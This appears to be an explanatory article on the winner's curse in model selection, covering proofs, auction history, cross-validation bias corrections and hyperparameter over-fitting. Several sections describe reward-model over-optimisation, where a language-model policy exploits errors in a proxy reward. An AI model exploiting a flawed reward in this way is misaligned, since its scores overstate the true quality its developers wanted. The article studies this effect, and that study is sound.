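# The winner's curse in cross-validated model selection and in reward-model optimisation

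## Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

The winner's curse is the tendency of the top-scoring candidate in a comparison to score higher than its true quality warrants. It affects anyone who measures several options with some error and keeps the one that measured best. It affects a statistician who picks the regression model with the best validation score, and it seems to affect an engineer who tunes a language model until an automatic judge rates its answers highly. It is also called the optimizer's curse, a name the decision analysts Smith and Winkler introduced in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

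In the simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options, each with a true value of zero. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so each estimate is unbiased. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, but the chosen option's true value is still zero.

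The measurements were unbiased, so the 0.85 must come from choosing the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high.

### The proof

A candidate's *true value* is how well it does on what the chooser cares about, averaged over all future cases. Its *proxy score* is the measurable number that the chooser uses instead. Candidate $i$ has score $s_i = v_i + e_i$, where $v_i$ is its true value and $e_i$ is the error. The *optimism gap* is the selected candidate's score minus its true value.

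Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate with the highest true value. They may or may not be the same one. Then

$$s_w - v_w \;\ge\; s_w - v_b \;\ge\; s_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than $w$. The noise doesn't affect which candidate is $b$, so if the scores are unbiased, $s_b - v_b$ averages zero over the noise. The winner's expected optimism gap is therefore at least zero.

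*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out much the same argument for students. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. The gap is zero only if noise never causes another candidate to outscore the best one.

How big the gap gets does depend on the details. Take $K$ candidates of equal true value whose scores carry independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected gap is $\sigma$ times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals, which is

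$$m_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ the chance that one draw falls below $x$. (One draw lands at $x$, the other $K-1$ fall below it, and any of the $K$ could be the one on top.) Gwern Branwen's web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values up to $K = 200$. The value for 1,000 follows from the integral, which also appears, doubled, in John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*. The last column below is a popular shortcut, which is really an upper bound and a loose one for small $K$.

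| Candidates $K$ | Expected top score, in standard deviations | $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

When candidates are equally good, the best score among ten overstates true performance by about one and a half standard deviations, and adding another 990 candidates increases the excess by only 1.7 more. Suppose 100 classifiers are each right 80% of the time, and someone scores each on its own 400 test cases. Each score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the best of the hundred will be about 85%. Using four times as many test cases would halve the excess.

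In practice everyone scores the candidates on the same cases, which makes their errors similar and shrinks the gap between the winner's score and its true performance. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the chooser takes it. If the errors always match, they can't affect which option wins, so the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the average gap is zero.

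### From oil leases to decision analysis

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, coined the term "winner's curse" in 1971. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had once won every tract it bid on in a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and it wanted to avoid a repeat.

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains the logic using an auction in which several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each company relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid highest and win. The variation was large in the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler distinguishes two versions of the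 curse. The winner can pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract can be worth less than the winner's experts estimated. The second version is the optimism gap, which can occur even when the winner makes a profit.

Selecting the highest estimate can produce an overestimate even when the estimates are too low on average. Thaler describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

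In an auction, each bidder has one estimate and the highest is selected. Harrison and March (1984) wrote about managers choosing among their own options, and called the difference between a decision's actual and estimated value "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler proved that this surprise is, on average, a disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. As a remedy, they proposed shrinking each estimate towards a prior guess before choosing.

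Some of their numbers were wrong. Besides the three equal options, they had simulated three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, to see how the curse fades as the options move apart. A reader noticed that the results looked off, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. At a separation of 1 the expected disappointment is 0.54, where the paper had 0.22. At a separation of 2 it is 0.21, where the paper had 0.05. The curse does fade with separation, only much more slowly than readers of the original would think. (Ben-Haim's notes, from twelve years later, still reprint the old figures.)

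### Gap, loss and turnover

Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model and don't describe it further. The withdrawn figures are consistent with a simple slip. They match the winner's score minus the true value of the *best* option, when they should have used the true value of the option *chosen*. At a separation of 2, for example, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time and otherwise nearly always takes the middle one, which is worse by 2. The chosen option is therefore worse than the best by about 0.16 on average, which is the difference between the corrected figure of 0.21 and the withdrawn figure of 0.05.

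That cost has its own name. *Selection loss* is the true value of the best available candidate minus the true value of the selected one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, write down how it relates to the optimism gap. Their subject is the randomised experiment in which a firm tries several versions of something and keeps the one that did best, and their identity, in the notation above, is

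$$\underbrace{s_w - v_w}_{\text{optimism gap}} \;=\; (s_w - v_b) \;+\; \underbrace{(v_b - v_w)}_{\text{selection loss}} .$$

With unbiased scores, the middle term averages zero or more, because the expected maximum of several scores is at least the maximum of their expectations. The average selection loss therefore can't exceed the average optimism gap, but it can be much smaller. With Smith and Winkler's three equal options, the gap is 0.85 and the loss is zero, because every choice is equally good. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the optimizer isn't necessarily making a bad decision, and that the problem is believing the decision's estimated value.

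When scores are biased, the amount by which the winner is overestimated may not reflect the loss from choosing the wrong candidate. A judge who scores every candidate too low and ranks them in reverse order doesn't overestimate the winner, but picks the worst candidate and so causes the largest possible loss.

The distinction matters when correcting for the curse, because data set aside for an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance can't be used to find the winner. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the uncorrected method, which picks the treatment with the highest average over all the data, was best at limiting selection loss whenever the treatments really differed. But it estimated the winner's performance poorly unless the differences were large.

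*Turnover* is the point beyond which selecting harder, from more candidates or with more optimisation, lowers the true value of the winner while its proxy score still rises. It never occurs among equally good options, because the chooser can't end up with a worse one. Going from 3 such options to 1,000 raises the optimism gap from 0.85 to 3.24, but the winner's true value stays at zero. Turnover can occur when an editor ranks drafts by length. Among very short drafts, the longer ones probably say more, so picking the longest of three helps. Picking the longest of a thousand gets the editor the most padded draft, even though it scores higher than the longest of three.

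### Two places where people choose by score

When data are scarce, analysts can use *cross-validation* to estimate how well a statistical model will predict new cases. An analyst with 1,000 records might split them into ten equal parts, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The cross-validation score is the average of the ten scores. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives five or ten parts as the popular choices. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each test uses a single record.

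The cross-validation score describes a procedure for fitting models more than any one fitted model, as *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) emphasises. Each of the ten models above was trained on only 900 records. Models usually improve with more data, so on average the score slightly understates how well the final model, fitted to all 1,000 records, performs.

For a single model, then, cross-validation is nearly unbiased and if anything pessimistic. But analysts usually cross-validate dozens of candidates with different variables or settings and keep the best. The winning score can then be too optimistic, just as the winning students overbid for the coin jars even though the students' guesses tended to be low. When the score is a cross-validation estimate, the optimism gap is also called *selection-induced bias*. The usual protection is a *held-out set*,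 data that the analyst uses only to estimate the performance of the candidate already selected. Because these data are kept out of both fitting and selection, luck in them can't have affected which candidate won.

The second setting starts from a *policy*, a system that chooses actions or outputs. Here it is often a language model producing answers to prompts. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a *reward model* on these comparisons to predict how good people will judge an answer to be. In the usual set-up the reward model gives answer A a number $r_A$ and answer B a number $r_B$, and training adjusts the numbers so that

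$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward is a proxy score for what the developers want, and the policy's answers are the candidates.

The simplest way to use it is *best-of-n*: draw $n$ answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest reward. Another is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that high-reward answers become more likely. To compare how hard the two methods push, researchers measure how far the optimised policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, using the *KL divergence*

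$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the optimised one always gives the first, it is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In the reward-model setting KL divergence plays roughly the part that the number of candidates plays in the table above.

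Experimenters can see an optimism gap only if they know the true value. They therefore sometimes treat one score, called the *gold reward*, as the true value and measure how far the proxy departs from it.

### Bad luck and the wrong yardstick

Suppose a visitor to a city picks the restaurant with the highest average online rating from a list of forty, each with five reviews. The top restaurant probably owes part of its rank to a few diners who happened to be in a good mood. This kind of error, which would come out differently on a fresh sample, is called *sampling noise*. Five new reviews of the same restaurant would probably average lower. With five thousand reviews per restaurant, the noise would almost disappear.

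Now suppose the reviewers are mostly tourists who rate the view, but the visitor cares about the food. The top-rated restaurant is on a rooftop with a good view. Five thousand more reviews will confirm its rating, and so will any reviews the visitor set aside beforehand as a check. This is *systematic error*, which remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Here it comes from a *misaligned proxy*, a score that measures something other than the true value.

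A model with the wrong functional form can have a similar effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case without noise in which the chosen treatment's predicted result is comparable to the best attainable result, but its actual result is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help in this case.

Researchers often group these problems together. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, apply the auction term to policies that exploit a learned model's prediction errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, relate their subject to selection bias in model choice and call reward-model over-optimisation "the corresponding phenomenon" in training language models on human feedback.

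The chain of inequalities in the proof shows that the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the error on the truly best candidate, whether the errors are random or systematic. Unbiasedness is needed only for the last step, which sets that error to zero on average. A misaligned proxy doesn't guarantee this, and the proof doesn't establish what happens to the true value as selection becomes stronger.

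A reward model's errors can be of both kinds. It learns from a finite number of comparisons, and training it on a fresh batch would produce somewhat different mistakes, much like sampling noise. But the people making the comparisons may also prefer, say, confident answers to correct ones, and a fresh batch from the same people won't remove that bias. Once training is over, even the accidental mistakes no longer change. The reward model overrates the same answer every time it scores it, so drawing more answers only gives the policy more chances to find overrated ones.

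Choosing a model by cross-validation and optimising a policy against a reward model both tend to produce a score above the true value, but they may or may not do so through the same mechanism. If the gap is sampling noise, it should shrink as the data behind the score grow, and a held-out set should reveal it. If the proxy is misaligned, a held-out set scored by the same proxy will give a similarly inflated score, and further optimisation may make the outcome worse.

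## Choosing among many regression models of equal merit

If every candidate model is equally good, the winner's lead is due entirely to chance. Regression models come close to this when an analyst has many possible predictors and most of them are useless. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) simulates this case and proposes a correction that needs only the cross-validation scores the analyst already has.

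### Scoring a model by its predictions

Their models are Bayesian, so fitting one to data $y$ gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best set. Averaging over that range gives a predictive density $p_k(\tilde y_i \mid y)$, which is how likely model $k$ makes each possible new observation $\tilde y_i$. The model's true value $v_k$ is its *expected log predictive density*, or elpd, for a new data set of the same size $n$:

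$$v_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_k(\tilde y_i \mid y)\big] ,$$

where the expectation averages over the new observations that the real process could produce. A model does well if it gives high probability to what then happens. The logarithm is a common choice because, as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, explain, it is essentially the only score that both rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

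Nobody knows the real process, so the analyst uses the leave-one-out estimate as the score $s_k$. With $y_{-i}$ for the data without observation $i$, it is

$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}) .$$

Refitting the model $n$ times would be slow, so McLatchie and Vehtari fit it once, then reweight the plausible parameter values. To approximate a fit without observation $i$, they give more weight to values that make that observation unlikely.

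The analyst picks the model $w$ with the highest leave-one-out score. The selection-induced bias is the optimism gap on this scale:

$$\text{bias} = s_w - v_w .$$

McLatchie and Vehtari call the bias negligible when it is small compared with the standard error of the score. Their rule of thumb for choosing between two models is that a difference of more than 4 is safe to act on. If the difference has a standard error of 2, a lead of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 98% that the leading model is better.

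### One useful predictor among a hundred

McLatchie and Vehtari simulated data sets of 100 observations each. The outcome depended on an intercept and at most one predictor, whose coefficient $\beta$ ranged from 0 up towards 1. They adjusted the noise to keep the outcome's total variance at 1. The $K$ candidate models were a baseline with only an intercept and $K-1$ models that each added one predictor. They selected the model with the best leave-one-out score and measured its performance on separate test data.

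The optimism gap was negligible with two candidates but large with 100. In the larger case, they judged it unsafe to choose by the leave-one-out score until $\beta$ passed about 0.3. Above that, the useful predictor consistently scored best and the gap closed.

McLatchie and Vehtari compared the winner's test performance with that of the best available model and found the selection loss negligible at every value of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is tiny, the best available model is the baseline, because estimating a tiny coefficient from 100 points adds more error than it removes. An analyst who trusted the scores would have chosen an acceptable model but badly overestimated how well it predicts.

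A large-sample approximation gives a sense of the sizes. Let $z$ be a useless predictor's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, so that $z$ is roughly a standard normal draw. Adding the predictor to the baseline changes the estimated and true performance by about

$$\Delta s \approx \frac{z^2}{2} - 1, \qquad \Delta v \approx -\frac{z^2}{2} .$$

A chance correlation that runs through the whole data set survives the removal of any one observation, so it raises the leave-one-out score. It also gives the model a coefficient that is wrong for new data. The largest of 99 such $z^2$ values averages about 7.7. The useless predictor with that value therefore seems to beat the baseline by about 2.85 but is actually worse by about 3.85, an optimism gap of about 6.7. By the rule of four, the loss is just small enough to be negligible, while the gap is too large to be.

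The approximation also explains the threshold near 0.3. A predictor with a true coefficient of 0.2 raises the leave-one-out score by about 1.5 on average, so the luckiest useless predictor will usually raise it more. With a true coefficient of 0.3, the average rise is about 4.2.

Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, compared nested models on 2,000 simulated data sets of 128 observations each. When two models predicted about equally well, the estimated and true differences in predictive performance were again strongly negatively correlated, and both were highly skewed.

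### Estimating the bias from the candidates' spread

With real data the analyst can't see the true performance. McLatchie and Vehtari therefore estimate how big a lead luck alone would produce. They start by supposing that every candidate is exactly as good as the baseline, so that each candidate's leave-one-out difference from the baseline, $d_k$, is noise. They then treat these differences as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_K$. The best of them should be about $\sigma_K$ times the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals, for which they use an approximation by the statistician Gunnar Blom:

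$$S^{(K)} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-\alpha}{K-2\alpha+1}\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the point below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. The right $\alpha$ for large samples is between 0.39 and 0.5. To be cautious, McLatchie and Vehtari use 0.5, which simplifies the fraction to $1 - 1/(2K)$. For ten candidates, the formula gives the 95th percentile, 1.64, compared with an exact value of 1.54. For 100, it gives the 99.5th percentile, 2.58, compared with an exact value of 2.51.

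They still need $\sigma_K$. The differences have a long right tail, as the $z^2$ in the approximation above would suggest, and winners come from that tail. So they ignore the lower half of the differences and fit half a bell curve to those above the median $\hat m_K$:

$$\hat\sigma_K = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k:\,d_k \ge \hat m_K} (d_k - \hat m_K)^2 } .$$

Suppose there are ten candidates, the median difference is $-0.5$, and the five differences above it are $-0.4$, 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.2. Their distances from the median are 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, and the squares add up to 11.44. That gives $\hat\sigma_K = \sqrt{2 \times 11.44/10} \approx 1.51$ and a threshold of $1.645 \times 1.51 \approx 2.5$. The best candidate, at 2.2, is below the threshold, so the analyst has no good reason to think that any of the ten beats the baseline. With 100 candidates and the same spread, the threshold would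 be $2.576 \times 1.51 \approx 3.9$, so a lead of 3 would be convincing among ten candidates but not among 100.

In simulations with $\beta = 0$, the threshold closely matched the average best difference over 100 data sets. McLatchie and Vehtari also tried it on ten models of whether cash grants to poor mothers affect their babies' brain activity, using the model with the median score as the baseline. One model exceeded the threshold and another came very close. They suggest that an analyst worried about selection bias could average these two models instead of choosing between them.

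The threshold estimates how far luck raises the winner's score above the baseline. The optimism gap is larger, because the winner's true performance tends to be below the baseline. McLatchie and Vehtari therefore multiply the threshold by 1.5 when they correct a score. In the example, this gives an estimated gap of 3.7 for ten candidates and 5.8 for a hundred.

The factor of 1.5 is the weakest part of the method, and they say openly that it is a heuristic. It rests on a correlation of about $-0.8$ between cross-validation scores and true performance in a single example by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. A factor of 1 would suit no correlation and a factor of 2 a correlation of $-1$, which is what the large-sample approximation gives. When McLatchie and Vehtari tried 1, 1.5 and 2 in one of their simulations, 2 fitted best for models with ordinary normal priors on the coefficients. (A *prior*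 is the range of parameter values that the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data.)

A larger correction isn't always safer. Berman and colleagues found that some resampling corrections turned an overestimate into an underestimate when treatments were nearly tied. When one treatment was clearly better, the bias was small and correcting it mostly added noise.

McLatchie and Vehtari provide a diagnostic for the assumption about the tail. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible family of curves for extreme values, to the largest differences. Its shape parameter $\hat k$ measures how slowly the tail thins out. At one half or above, the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation estimated from the data would mean little. If $\hat k$ is too large, they recommend using the bootstrap instead, or nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each fold.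 The diagnostic needs at least ten models and doesn't test whether the differences are independent.

### Forward search

Analysts with many predictors often use *forward search*, which adds them one at a time. It starts from the baseline, tries every model with one predictor, and keeps the one with the best score. It then tries adding each remaining predictor to that model, and so on. With 100 predictors there are about $10^{30}$ possible subsets, but forward search fits at most 5,050 models.

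The first few steps usually add useful predictors. Once these have run out, each step adds whichever useless predictor happened to look best, and these chance gains accumulate in the score.

Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, measured the result with 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered. They simulated 50 data sets at each sample size and used ten-fold cross-validation to guide the search. During the search, the cross-validation score rose far above performance on independent test data. The two agreed on average for the model with no predictors and the model with all of them, because neither involves selection. For the models in between, the gap shrank as the sample size grew from 100 to 200 to 400, but it was still visible at 400.

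The selection loss was also serious here. With 100 observations, the models that cross-validation selected predicted about as badly as a model with no predictors, or worse. A long search can add dozens of bad coefficients, whereas a single choice among one-predictor models can add only one.

To correct the search, McLatchie and Vehtari compare each step's best improvement with the threshold for that step. If the improvement is larger, they keep it unchanged. If it is smaller, they subtract 1.5 times the threshold, which always turns the improvement into a decline. In the ten-candidate example, the apparent gain of 2.2 becomes a loss of about 1.5. They then add up the corrected steps and stop where the running total peaks.

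They tested this on the same kind of simulated data. The corrected curve peaked close to the point where further predictors stopped helping on test data. The correction still understated the bias slightly with 100 observations, but the bias was negligible once there were more than four observations per predictor. On four real data sets, the correction was sometimes too weak for small models, and on one, a sonar signal classification task, it was too strong. Even so, the models at the peak of the corrected score predicted better than those at the peak of the uncorrected score.

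### A biased score can still choose well

Piironen and Vehtari write a model's score as its true performance plus an error, the same decomposition as in the proof of the winner's curse. They call unbiasedness "intrinsically unimportant" for choosing a model, because the scores only have to rank the models correctly. For example, adding 5 to every score would bias them all without changing which model is selected.

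A biased score can even lead to the better model more often than an unbiased one. Suppose model A is better than model B by 1 point. An unbiased method estimates this difference with a normal error of standard deviation 2, so it picks A 69% of the time. A biased method estimates the difference as 0.5 on average, but its normal error has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it picks A 98% of the time.

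Their simulations include a method of this kind. They first averaged over many possible models to get a *reference model*, then looked for small models whose predictions stayed close to it. This closeness is a biased measure of performance because the reference model isn't the truth, but it varies much less from one data set to the next than cross-validation does. With 100 observations, this approach found models with 10 to 15 predictors that performed nearly as well as the reference model, while cross-validation failed badly on the same data.

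None of the selection methods tested predicted better on average than the reference model. In keeping with this, Vehtari's blog post *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* recommends choosing sensible priors and not selecting a model, even though it also announces the correction.

### When the bias builds up

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, follow $K$ already fitted models as validation cases arrive one by one. Let $u_k$ be model $k$'s total score so far, measured from its expected total, and let $Y_k$ be the chance part of its score on the next case. The *selection premium* is what a chooser expects to gain in apparent score by waiting for that case before picking:

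$$\varphi_K(u) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k (u_k + Y_k)\Big] - \max_k u_k .$$

The premium is largest when all the models are tied. If scores on a single case are bounded, it falls to zero once the leading model is too far ahead for one case to change the order. When the models are equally good, the expected premiums over all $n$ cases sum to the whole bias in the winner's total score.

For equally good models, this total grows like $\sqrt{n}$. With normal scores, the 26th case adds a tenth as much as the first. More generally, the first fraction $\alpha$ of a large validation set produces about $\sqrt\alpha$ of the final bias, so the first 1% produces 10% and the first quarter produces half. This holds for any correlation between the models, as long as the scores have finite variance. If some models are truly better than others, the bias is no larger than if they were equal.

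The paper also remarks that the bias builds up mainly in the first $\sqrt n$ cases, but this claim doesn't follow from its theorem. With 10,000 cases, the first $\sqrt n$ are 100 cases, or 1%, and produce only a tenth of the bias.

The bias in the total can grow while the bias in the average shrinks, because dividing $\sqrt n$ by $n$ gives $1/\sqrt n$.

The regression simulation behaves differently because McLatchie and Vehtari refit the models to each data set. As data accumulate, the coefficients of useless predictors shrink towards zero and the models' predictions converge. In the large-sample approximation, the total gap among 100 candidates stays near 6.7 regardless of the number of observations, $n$, so the gap per observation falls like $1/n$. But the standard error of the difference between two such models shrinks just as fast, so the winner's lead looks just as significant as $n$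 grows.

*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) reports a similar problem with indices that summarise patients' other illnesses. When the candidate indices were nearly equal, the bias didn't shrink relative to the standard error as the sample grew. A standard correction that ignored the selection gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 94% of the time with one candidate but only 70% with 100. Repeating the selection inside every bootstrap resample kept the figure near 92%.

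### Candidates scored on the same data

McLatchie and Vehtari treat the candidates' differences as independent, although scoring every model on the same observations gives them similar errors.

Suppose $K$ equally good candidates have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Each error is then a shared part plus an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shared part averages zero and can't affect which candidate wins, so the expected optimism gap is

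$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K ,$$

where $m_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.9 it is $0.79\sigma$, where independent errors would give $2.51\sigma$. The direction of the effect is general. By Slepian's lemma, which *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* states, normal variables with the same variances have a larger expected maximum when they are less correlated.

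The correction still works when every pair of candidates is equally correlated, because McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the spread from the differences between candidates, and the error they share cancels out. It is less accurate when the candidates form clusters. If the 100 candidates are really ten groups of near-copies, there are only about ten independent candidates to choose from, and the multiplier for 100 is too large. McLatchie and Vehtari also found the opposite error. When they used priors that pull coefficients strongly towards zero, the candidates' predictions became more alike, and the correction was slightly too small with 100 observations.

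An analyst could drop the independence assumption by estimating the correlations. Kissel and Lei (2022), in *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison*, prove that the largest error among many cross-validation scores behaves like the largest of a set of normal variables with matching correlations. Their result allows more models than observations, but it requires the models to be stable, meaning that replacing one training observation barely changes their predictions. Normality is still doubtful for the difference between the scores of two nearly identical models, because Sivula and colleagues show that this difference can in some situations stay skewed however large the sample.

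In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) bound the expected largest error among $K$ candidates without assuming that the errors are normal. Their upper bound is $c\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the sum of the error variances and $c$ is $\sqrt{(K-1)/(2K)}$ if the errors are independent and $(K-1)/K$ if no two are negatively correlated. For 100 independent errors with equal variance $\sigma^2$, the bound is about $7\sigma$, nearly three times the value for normal errors, so it is more useful as a guarantee than as an estimate.

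They also measured what sharing does in practice. They took eight configurations of one language model, with different prompts and sampling settings, and a budget of 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Either all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, or each answered its own eight. With shared questions the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and with separate questions by about 21.4. (Viakhirev and colleagues report 3.09 and 18.87, because they measure from the best configuration's true accuracy; the selection loss makes up the rest.)

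Much of that difference comes from having eight questions per configuration instead of 64. With separate questions, the largest of the eight errors averaged 24.1 points. Giving each configuration 64 questions of its own would divide this by about $\sqrt 8$, to 8.5, whereas with 64 shared questions it was 5.2. Sharing therefore removed roughly 40% of the largest error at an equal number of questions per configuration. The experiment leaves out an effect that mattered in the regressions, where a lucky sample makes a model with a useless predictor worse. Viakhirev and colleagues scored each configuration once and never refitted it, so a lucky sample of questions could raise a configuration's score but couldn't make the configuration worse.

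## Tuning a classifier until its cross-validation score misleads

Many models have settings that an analyst must choose before fitting, such as how strongly to smooth the predictions. Analysts usually leave these *hyperparameters* to a search program, which adjusts them step by step to improve the cross-validation score. The search can reach a good candidate and then move on to a worse one that scores better. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that this happens even when the score measures the right thing. The paper's scores are errors, so lower is better, and the optimism gap is the true error minus the estimated one.

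### Turnover with 64 data points

Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, labels a new case by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training cases. A formula called a kernel defines the similarity. The simple kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \exp\Big(-\eta\sum_j (x_j-x'_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The flexible kernel gives each feature $j$ its own $\eta_j$, so tuning can in effect switch off a feature that doesn't matter. If all the $\eta_j$ are equal, it reduces to the simple kernel. Both kernels also need a smoothing parameter $\lambda$.

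Cawley and Talbot drew points in two dimensions from four overlapping clouds, two for each class. Because they had designed the clouds, they knew that no classifier could have an error rate below about 12.4%. The flexible kernel reached 12.5% when they gave it 4,096 training points and tuned it on the true error, so the model had a suitable form for the problem.

They then generated 1,000 data sets of only 64 points each. On each one they tuned the flexible kernel's three hyperparameters to minimise the mean squared error in four-fold cross-validation. Averaged over the 1,000 data sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error also fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise. The rise was slow on average but much larger in one data set they plotted separately.

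Cross-validation estimates the same mean squared error that the analyst cares about, so the proxy is not misaligned, and for any fixed setting the estimate is nearly unbiased. A fresh sample of 64 points would have misled the search in a different direction. Sampling noise alone can cause turnover, which may be more familiar from reward models.

### Why the search overshoots

A simple model shows why. Suppose the true error is bowl-shaped around the best setting, which we can place at zero, and that noise tilts the bowl at random:

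$$\text{true error} = G_0 + \tfrac{a}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \text{score} = G_0 + \tfrac{a}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \xi\cdot\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of $d$ hyperparameters, and $\xi$ is a random slope with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ in each direction. The score of any fixed setting is unbiased, but the lowest score is at $-\xi/a$ instead of at zero. The expected squared distance between these two points is $N = d s^2/a^2$.

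Let the search start at a squared distance $R$ from the best setting and move in a straight line towards the lowest score. When it has covered a fraction $f$ of the way, the expected excess of the true error over $G_0$ is

$$\tfrac{a}{2}\big[(1-f)^2R + f^2N\big].$$

This is smallest at $f = R/(R+N)$, which is always less than 1. The score keeps improving until the search ends, but the true error, on average, starts rising before then. If $R = 3N$, the best stopping point is three quarters of the way through the search, and continuing to the end raises the expected excess error to a third above its minimum.

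Each additional hyperparameter adds a direction in which noise can shift the search, so $N$ grows in proportion to the number of hyperparameters, $d$. $N$ is seven times as large with 14 hyperparameters as with two. More data reduce $N$, because $s^2$ is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size.

Cawley and Talbot make the general point by splitting the error of the selection score. Let $G(\theta)$ be the true error of a setting and $g(\theta;D)$ its score on a data set $D$. Then

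$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-G)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[g]-G\big)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\mathbb{E}[g])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

where the expectations average over data sets. As with the regression models, a bias shared by every setting doesn't affect the choice, but variance does. A flexible model gives the search more ways to take advantage of that variance.

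They also showed how much the score's variance can matter even when the score is unbiased. They kept one training set of 256 points, drew 100 validation sets of 64 points, and chose the hyperparameters again with each. Some of the chosen models were far too wiggly and others far too smooth, so over-fitting the selection score can produce a model that under-fits the data. With validation sets of 256 points, the choices clustered closer to the best setting and the true errors varied less.

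### A flexible kernel against a simple one

To see whether this matters on realistic data, Cawley and Talbot compared the two kernels on 13 standard benchmarks. Each benchmark came with 100 ready-made splits into training and test data, except for two of the larger ones, which had 20. Cawley and Talbot tuned each kernel on each training set by minimising the sum of squared leave-one-out errors, a score called PRESS.

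Since the flexible kernel contains the simple one, its best setting must be at least as good. Yet the simple kernel had the lower average test error on ten of the 13 benchmarks, and the flexible kernel was significantly better on only one. On eight benchmarks the flexible kernel had the better selection score and the worse test error. Five of the 13 show the range of results:

| Data set | Training cases | Features | Selection score, simple / flexible | Test error, simple / flexible |
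|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 / 37.0 | 16.7% / 22.8% |
| breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 70.6 / 66.8 | 26.7% / 28.8% |
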